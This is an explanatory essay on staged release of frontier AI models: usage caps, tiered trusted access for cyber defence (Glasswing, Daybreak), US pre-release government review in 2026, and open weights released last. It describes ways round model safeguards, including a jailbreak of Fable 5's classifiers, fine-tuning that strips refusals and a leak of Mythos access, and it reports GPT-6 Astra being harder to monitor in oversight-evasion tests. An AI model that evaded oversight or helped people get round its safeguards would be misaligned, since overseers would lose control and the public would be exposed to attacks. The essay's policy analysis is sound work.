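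Suppose a shop uses an AI model to handle complaints, and the model can grant refunds of up to $50. If the developer caps the first stage at 10,000 conversations, with at most one refund in each, the model can't pay out more than $500,000 in mistaken refunds. A cap on conversations alone wouldn't limit the total, because one conversation could end in a refund of any size. The financial caps are useful largely because regulators set them in money.

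For an AI model, a cap on users or queries would limit how many people get bad medical advice or have their private data exposed. But the regulator would have to define the units carefully. One business customer may build the model into an app with a million users, so a cap has to count the app's users. One person may also open many accounts, which is easier with an AI service that doesn't check identity than with a bank, which must.

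Queries vary even more than users. One may be a request for a recipe, and another may set an agent working on a company's computers for two days. For agents, it would make more sense to cap the money they can spend, the records they can change or the number of machines they can reach.

Such caps can't usefully limit harms that don't grow with use, like a cyberattack that needs only one good answer from the model. They also don't cover damage that continues outside the service. If the model writes faulty code during the capped stage, other companies may copy that code into products used by millions of people.

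Developers and regulators would also need to plan how to lift the cap. Xinja's deposits grew about 200-fold after it left the restricted stage, and an AI model that went from 10,000 users to 100 million would grow 10,000-fold. Raising the cap tenfold at a time would take four steps. Waiting two weeks at each of the three intermediate levels would add six weeks to the release and give the developer three chances to stop before the model reached all 100 million users.

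## Admitting trusted users first: tiered access to AI models

Developers whose models can find security flaws have restricted who uses those models first, because usage caps do little against cyberattacks. People who maintain important software get the model early and repair the flaws it finds, so fewer remain when attackers get an equally capable model.

### From access to installed repairs

To make computers safer with a restricted model, the developer first vets an organisation and gives it access. The organisation uses the model to find a flaw in a piece of software. Somebody confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch.

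A patch doesn't make people safer until they install it. With open-source software, whose code is public, a patch can even put people who haven't installed it in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

Suppose trusted users get a model on day 0 and attackers get an equally good one on day 120. The model finds a flaw on day 10, people take 30 days to confirm and report it, and the maintainers release a patch 14 days later, on day 54. If half of the machines still unpatched install the patch every 30 days, the share protected t days after its release is 1 − 2^(−t/30). By day 120, 66 days after the release, 78% of machines are protected. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

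| Case | Patch released | Machines protected by day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | Day 54 | 78% |
| The model finds the flaw on day 1 | Day 45 | 82% |
| The report waits another 60 days for review | Day 114 | 13% |
| Users install the patch twice as fast | Day 54 | 95% |

Finding the flaw sooner helps a little, but installing the fix faster helps much more. A long queue for human review removes most of the benefit. A model that found twice as many flaws would not protect more people if reviewers and maintainers could handle no more flaws than before.

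### Project Glasswing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started the best-known programme of this kind. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that Claude Mythos Preview would go to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. That flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

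On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet its security requirements before they got access to the model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a much broader application system that the company opened in October. It has three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to the most permissive one.

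| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks and the tools for them | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

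Individuals prove their identity with an official photo ID. Organisations must also confirm that they have certain security controls, including background checks for the two upper tiers. A company applying for Red Team Access also needs evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI admitted far more people from the start. A week after Glasswing began, the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber and said it would expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a successor in limited preview.

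OpenAI also launched Daybreak, which combines its models with tools for finding and fixing flaws. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's programme, though still carefully gated. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak by September 3, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Daybreak's Blue tier supports common defensive work with OpenAI's ordinary models, and its Red tier offers specialised models for more sensitive work.

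OpenAI has similar schemes for biology. In April it offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to selected customers such as Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier that lets vetted organisations use its ordinary models for biological work. Applicants must explain who they are and what they plan to do.

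The argument for giving defenders a head start is much weaker in biology. Maintainers can patch software in weeks, but a new drug takes years to test, so a few months of early access won't make a treatment ready before the public gets the model. Vetting in biology mostly serves to keep a dangerous ability away from people who might misuse it. The closest thing to a head start is Rosalind Biodefense, in which OpenAI pays for trusted developers to build tools for the next biological threat. Some of these tools, such as software for detecting outbreaks, might be ready fairly soon.

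### What the programmes found and repaired

After a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to the May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

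The figures for open-source software are much more detailed. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models, including Mythos Preview, have found. It showed these counts on November 2.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Candidates the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
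| Reports acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Flaws patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw. The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so most of the findings appear to be real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without that outside review, and some of them may be false alarms.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The share was similar in May, at 75 of 530 serious flaws. Anthropic gave three reasons then: most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some patches had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. By November the 90 days had passed for everything reported before early August, so the first reason was less convincing. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they had asked Anthropic to send reports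 more slowly.

OpenAI has published better results from a smaller effort. In Patch the Planet, it works with the security firm Trail of Bits on open-source projects. ITPro reported that the effort began with just over 30 projects, including Python and cURL. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, it now covers 65 projects and has identified 1,885 issues. OpenAI and its partners produced 661 patches, and maintainers accepted 458 of them, enough to cover about 24% of the issues. The two companies count findings differently, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but some of the difference is probably because maintainers can deal with a tested patch much faster than a bare report.

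Outsiders can check part of this record. In an early count, the security company VulnCheck found only one published flaw explicitly credited to Glasswing. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 733 identifiers in two standard catalogues of software flaws, though only some entries were public. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can later confirm that the details haven't changed.

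Neither company reports how many machines have installed the patches. In the example above, that number determined how much the head start helped.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

On June 9 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, which comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

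The public therefore received the model about two months after the Glasswing launch, but without the ability that had made Anthropic hold it back. Anthropic still divides access this way. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same model, with Mythos available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic also separates permissions by subject. In June it planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

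An ordering requirement would have to specify whether it applies to a model or to an ability. If it barred public release of the model until trusted users had finished their repairs, it would have blocked Fable 5, although more than 95% of that model's sessions never triggered the switch to Opus 4.8. If it covered only the ability to find and exploit flaws, it would have allowed Fable 5, but it would work only if the classifiers worked.

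The early evidence on the classifiers was good but incomplete. In a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. The safeguards also block harmless work, including most biology at launch.

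Anthropic made public release depend on the strength of these safeguards, not on how many flaws people had repaired. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that were good enough, but a week later it judged its own ready. That judgment may well have been right, but Anthropic's announcements before the launch named no test score or patch rate that outsiders could use to check it.

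A restriction on one named model also becomes outdated quickly. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5, part of Anthropic's ordinary product line, scores higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 on the two cybersecurity tests for which Anthropic reports both models' scores. Anthropic's verification tiers now cover its newer Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

### Who gets the head start

Early access is commercially valuable. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, all launch partners in Glasswing, sell security products and may win customers from rivals that don't have the model. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a British defence think tank, asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse those left out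 have. It also warns that other countries now depend on decisions made in Washington. Such decisions led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

Anthropic's October rules address some of this. They list the evidence that applicants need, and anyone turned down can apply again after seven days. But meeting the listed criteria for Red Team Access doesn't guarantee approval, and the only remedy in the rules is to apply to Anthropic again. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind. If a government made a trusted-user stage compulsory, it would be hard to justify letting a company choose the users when it also sells to them.

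Both companies also spread the benefits through other firms' products. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a customer using such a product might receive a suggested patch or a security alert but couldn't instruct the model directly. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar arrangement with security firms and consultancies. Such arrangements reach many more organisations and make misuse harder, but they strengthen the chosen firms, since their customers can get the results only through them.

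The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software have a different complaint, which is that they received thousands of reports from models most of them couldn't use. Individual maintainers can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security, and OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support. Credits don't solve the main problem, which is that maintainers lack time. Grants would shorten their queue if they paid for reviewing reports or testing patches, but paying for more scanning could lengthen it.

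Operators of critical infrastructure, who have to install the patches, have also long lacked the budget, staff and time for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI has promised such organisations, including water systems, local governments and community banks, $1 billion in subsidised access, most of it for use within six months. It is also training some of their staff, which may speed up patching more than access to another model would.

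### More partners, more leaks

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private chat group, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. They used information from an earlier leak at another company to guess where the model was hosted. They reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, but they still had access more than two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

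David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that each new partner made a leak more likely. If each partner independently had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

A leaked password is much less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account. Anthropic also keeps usage data for these models for 30 days by default, and its two upper tiers limit the number of users. These measures work only if the company notices the intruder, which may be hard when attackers and defenders both ask a model to look for flaws. Giving customers only finished patches and alerts avoids much of this risk, so a large programme could reserve direct access for the few people who need it.

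### When rivals catch up

On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so as early as December 2026, possibly without safeguards. RUSI reports that some open-weight models are already approaching the leading systems on cybersecurity tests, although the best closed models remain better at the hardest parts of an attack. Only 12% of reported open-source flaws had been patched by November, so attackers may well get such a model while most of the known flaws are still unpatched.

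Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadlines. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will aim from January 1, 2027 to publish details of a serious flaw after 30 days instead of 90, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic will usually withhold full technical details until 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it.

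The shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers but could expose users of projects that can't keep up. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a maintainer fixing ten of them one at a time would need 20 weeks. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project, but the flaws it holds back remain unpatched, and a rival's model could find them before they are fixed.

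None of this undoes the repairs that people have already made. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers would have had it as soon as the maintainers did. Even a short head start also lets companies check new code before they ship it, so they don't have to wait for millions of users to install a patch.

Once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, making defenders wait for approval no longer keeps that capability from attackers. It only leaves those defenders, such as a small hospital, with worse tools than the attackers have. A rule that puts trusted users first should therefore admit other defenders as soon as a comparable model is freely available, even if many vulnerabilities are still unpatched.

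## Giving the government a first look: the United States in 2026

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose who got its most capable model first. From June 2026, the US government wanted a say in such choices, and within weeks it had forced one company's models offline and delayed the launch of another's.

### The June order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to design two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models cross the threshold.

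The other was a voluntary framework for developers, who could ask the government whether a model they were building was covered. They could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The sequence is therefore government, then partners, then the public. The order limits the government's turn but sets no minimum or maximum time for the partners. It also doesn't specify what anyone must learn or fix before the public gets the model.

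Under the order, the partner stage is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that confirms software flaws and coordinates patches. The clearinghouse could help with patching, which was the slowest part of Glasswing. The models found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

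One clause says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause applies only to that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments, and one department used such a power ten days later.

The administration had argued for weeks about how strict to be. In early May some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Trump then declined to sign a draft. According to a comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he found the draft too regulatory, and the signed order was almost the same except that it cut the government's review from 90 days to 30.

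That cut helps defenders, because partners can't start looking for flaws until the government's review ends. In the earlier example, trusted users got a model 120 days before attackers had an equally good one, and 78% of machines had the patch by then. With a 30-day government review, the patch comes out on day 84 and reaches only 56% of machines in time. With a 90-day review, it comes out on day 144, after attackers already have the model. Government agencies could recover some of this time by searching for flaws themselves during the review.

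### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners on June 9, almost two months before the framework was due. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official, quoted by Axios, who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using either model. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

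The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

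Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others also doubted the danger. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). But a narrow way round the safeguards can be a sign of a broader one, and the government might reasonably have wanted time to look for it.

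The official whom Axios quoted gave another reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met this condition by changing Fable 5, because the condition depended on the state of the government's computers.

Anthropic changed the safeguards by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

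Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic says these commitments partly continue existing work and are partly its own proposals, so it isn't clear whether the government demanded any of them in return.

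Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back five days before the version built for the public. This sequence suggests that the government was concerned about who was using each version, not only what it could do. The shutdown, however, did not distinguish between users. California's suspension of Cruise still let the company test with a driver, but the Commerce Department's directive left Anthropic with no earlier stage to return to. Even the defenders in Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, although helping such defenders was one of the aims of the June order.

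### GPT-5.6 in preview

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. That claim seems inconsistent with the official's account of the earlier attempt to make Anthropic pause.

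Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

The preview began on June 26. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the customers needed the government's clearance, so OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback. The preview started with roughly 20 customers, none of them publicly named, and OpenAI expected to add more the next week.

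OpenAI complied, but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people defending computer systems. It said that complying was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks, while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

Outsiders had tested GPT-5.6 informally before the official partner preview. When the model launched, one software executive wrote that he had been testing it "for months", and another described losing access to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). At least one informal tester had therefore been shut out before the partner stage began.

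OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they hindered legitimate work. It had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated attempts to break the safeguards, and human experts were to keep trying for another two weeks. CAISI ran its own tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

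Ordinary use by 20 customers could reveal very little about rare faults. Even if none of them had trouble, and they were typical of later customers, as many as 14% of organisations could still have trouble after the full launch. Most of what anyone learned about safety in those weeks probably came from people trying to break the model.

On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials. He didn't say what they were, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). The public accounts also leave out which tests CAISI ran, what it found and what result would have stopped the launch.

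Without those details, it is hard to judge whether the preview was worthwhile. The two-week delay was probably justified if CAISI found a serious weakness that OpenAI had missed, but if the changes were small and OpenAI would have made them anyway, the preview mostly kept a useful product from its customers. Altman did call the government's technical capabilities "impressive", which is mild evidence that CAISI found something serious, though he also had good reason to be polite.

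### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. On August 4, officials went through it with a group of companies that also included Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House did not plan to show it to anyone else.

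What the public knows comes mostly from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to the reporters of Axios' *Scoop*. By their account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms.
- It excludes open models, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding them.
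- It limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, and calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model.
- Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they will release.

The storage rules and logs make sense because every extra copy of a model gives thieves another target, and a government system holding several companies' best models would be an especially attractive one.

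The preference for near-final versions makes test results more likely to hold for the model the public gets. But the later the government sees a model, the harder it is to fix anything serious without missing the launch date. The developer may also have used the model internally for months before any official sees it. It might be better for the government to test an early version and then briefly check the final one, particularly for models that could be dangerous inside the company.

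The lack of a single office in charge could be a bigger problem. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but the June order doesn't specify who decides that a review has gone well. If the cyber office is satisfied and the Commerce Department isn't, a developer can't tell from the order which to follow. Lutnick wants approval from every relevant part of the government, which suggests that any one of them might be able to delay a model in practice.

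Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House wouldn't publish the framework, and the White House declined to comment. The June order makes the benchmarking process classified and doesn't require anyone to release the framework. There is a good argument for keeping the test questions and detailed results secret, since developers could train their models to do well on the questions and the results might help attackers. It is much harder to see why the length of the review, the names of the offices involved or the rules for choosing partners should be secret.

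Secrecy may also reduce participation, since companies outside the August briefing might not know enough about the process to opt in, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The leading companies can learn the process by going through it. After GPT-5.6's review, Altman expected the next one to be much smoother because OpenAI now understood the process. A smaller company with its first covered model would have no such experience, although many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework.

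*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't published the framework. It remained unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments.

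### Who counts as a trusted partner

Under the June order, developers and the government will select trusted partners together, but the only criteria are the two aims of secure innovation and stronger infrastructure. A bank, a security company and a hospital could all make a decent case for being selected, but so could a large software company that mainly wants to build products on the new model before its rivals can.

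By September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* was describing membership of the programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The confusion is understandable, because AI companies were already running their own partner lists. An organisation might have Anthropic's approval for Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak without knowing whether the government recognised either.

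The two cases from June don't settle who makes the final decision on which customers get access. OpenAI proposed the customers for GPT-5.6, and the government responded. Anthropic already had partners for Mythos 5, and the government approved a set of American partners for the model's return. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating over the rest, including the foreign members of Glasswing.

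Those foreign members matter for security as well as diplomacy. Much of the world's important software has maintainers in several countries, and a flaw in it endangers American users wherever its maintainers live. If the partner stage admits only American organisations, some of the people best placed to write a patch will get access only when the public does. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify either.

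### Releases after August

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first big test of the new arrangements, though OpenAI had slowed its release before the government's role became public. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI was expanding its safety tests and had paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements.

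By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed the government had reviewed Astra and said the review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it".

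OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it "in the coming days", with its strongest cyber capabilities still limited to a small group of trusted testers.

| Model | Selected organisations | Public | Government's known part |
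|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Mythos 5 from June 9, and again from June 26 | Fable 5 from June 9, and again from July 1 | Export controls from June 12 to June 30; CAISI tests of the safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | From June 26 | From July 9 | Request for a limited preview; clearance of customers; CAISI tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | From September 3 | Planned for a few days later | Review before release, of unreported length |
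| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, through Anthropic's verification programmes | Fable 5.2 | None mentioned on Anthropic's product page |

GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with partners, even though OpenAI had judged it to be below the company's critical threshold. OpenAI planned to keep Astra, which crossed that threshold, with partners for only a few days. The shorter period could have been sensible, since OpenAI had spent August on extra tests, the government may have had Astra for longer beforehand, and the public version lacked the most dangerous abilities. But without a published rule, outsiders can't tell whether the government applied a consistent standard to the two models or became more relaxed.

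A few days of early access for partners also does little for defence, since maintainers in Glasswing typically needed two weeks to patch a serious flaw. If defenders got a useful head start on Astra, it came from the continued limits on its cyber abilities, as it had with Fable 5.

Another concern about Astra may fall outside the June order. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this decline serious. The order's threshold is based on cyber capabilities. The framework reportedly refers more broadly to national security risks, which could include a model that humans struggle to supervise. But it doesn't define the phrase, so reviewers might or might not treat this as part of their job.

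There is less evidence about Anthropic's later models. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 doesn't mention a government review of that model or of Fable 5.2. A review may still have taken place, since Anthropic had promised in June to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security.

### Whether the process was voluntary

The administration maintains that it has not created a licence. When Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI also presented its limited preview as voluntary, although according to Smillie the company said it had received a green light.

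Officials could also point out that Anthropic had raised the alarm. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and basically said he had created a "cyber weapon". Sacks thought this had worried people more than it should have, but accepted there was "some truth to it". After hearing this from the developer, the government could hardly ignore the next few models of the same strength.

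Critics reply that a request isn't voluntary if a company expects punishment for refusing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that events had confirmed this reading of the June order. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that there was no law, no process and no oversight.

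Adam Conner makes the argument most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licence. But Anthropic lost its models within two weeks of the order, and OpenAI agreed to a limited launch two weeks after that. Conner concludes that the export controls are now an implicit threat to every frontier developer. He also grants that the government may have been right to act against Anthropic's models, and that another administration might have done the same.

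## Leaving the irreversible step until last: open weights

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's order because people could use the model only through services that the company could shut off. If it had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using the model. For this reason, an open-weights-last rule would require a developer to offer a model through its own service for a time before publishing the weights.

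### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

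Publishing weights also makes most safeguards optional. People who run a model themselves can leave out the filters that check requests and answers, so publishing Fable 5's weights would have given everyone the restricted Mythos 5.

A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on their own examples. Casper and colleagues report that when outside researchers attacked models designed to resist such tampering, even the best defences failed after several hundred training steps. A defence that withstood thousands of steps might not help much either, since an attacker may be able to run that many in minutes for tens of dollars.

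Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, at least for biology, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge. But one model trained this way could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. This approach may also work less well for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

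When a developer releases a model's weights, it loses its best source of evidence, which is seeing how people use the model, along with the ability to act on that evidence.

### The steps before the weights

The AI company Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, describes a possible sequence in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The developer first offers the model through a hosted service to a limited group, then to the public with monitoring. Next, it can add hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model on their own data without receiving the weights. The developer publishes the weights last, if at all.

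Hosted fine-tuning is a useful rehearsal for releasing open weights because customers can change the model while the developer can still cut off their access. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using it this way would usually allow harmful training data, to see what people might do with open weights. That gives more realistic evidence but lets some of the harm happen early. A careful attacker who knows the weights will be released can also wait for them instead of using the hosted service.

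In Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model, testing a product on users is worthless if nobody can reverse its release. Hosting an AI model before releasing its weights avoids this problem because the developer can test it on users and still withdraw it. But ordinary hosted use shows only how people behave with the safeguards on, so the developer also has to test the AI model with them removed.

To judge the risk of publishing the weights of its Inkling models, Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests. The copies were no more helpful for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than other open models, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add much risk.

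Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is already available. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so ten developers could each add a small amount of risk and together add a lot. A regulator would therefore also need to compare new models with a fixed reference.

Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing the decision on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case, but a regulator would still have to choose the tests. The length of the hosted stage is also unsettled. Solaiman notes that substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

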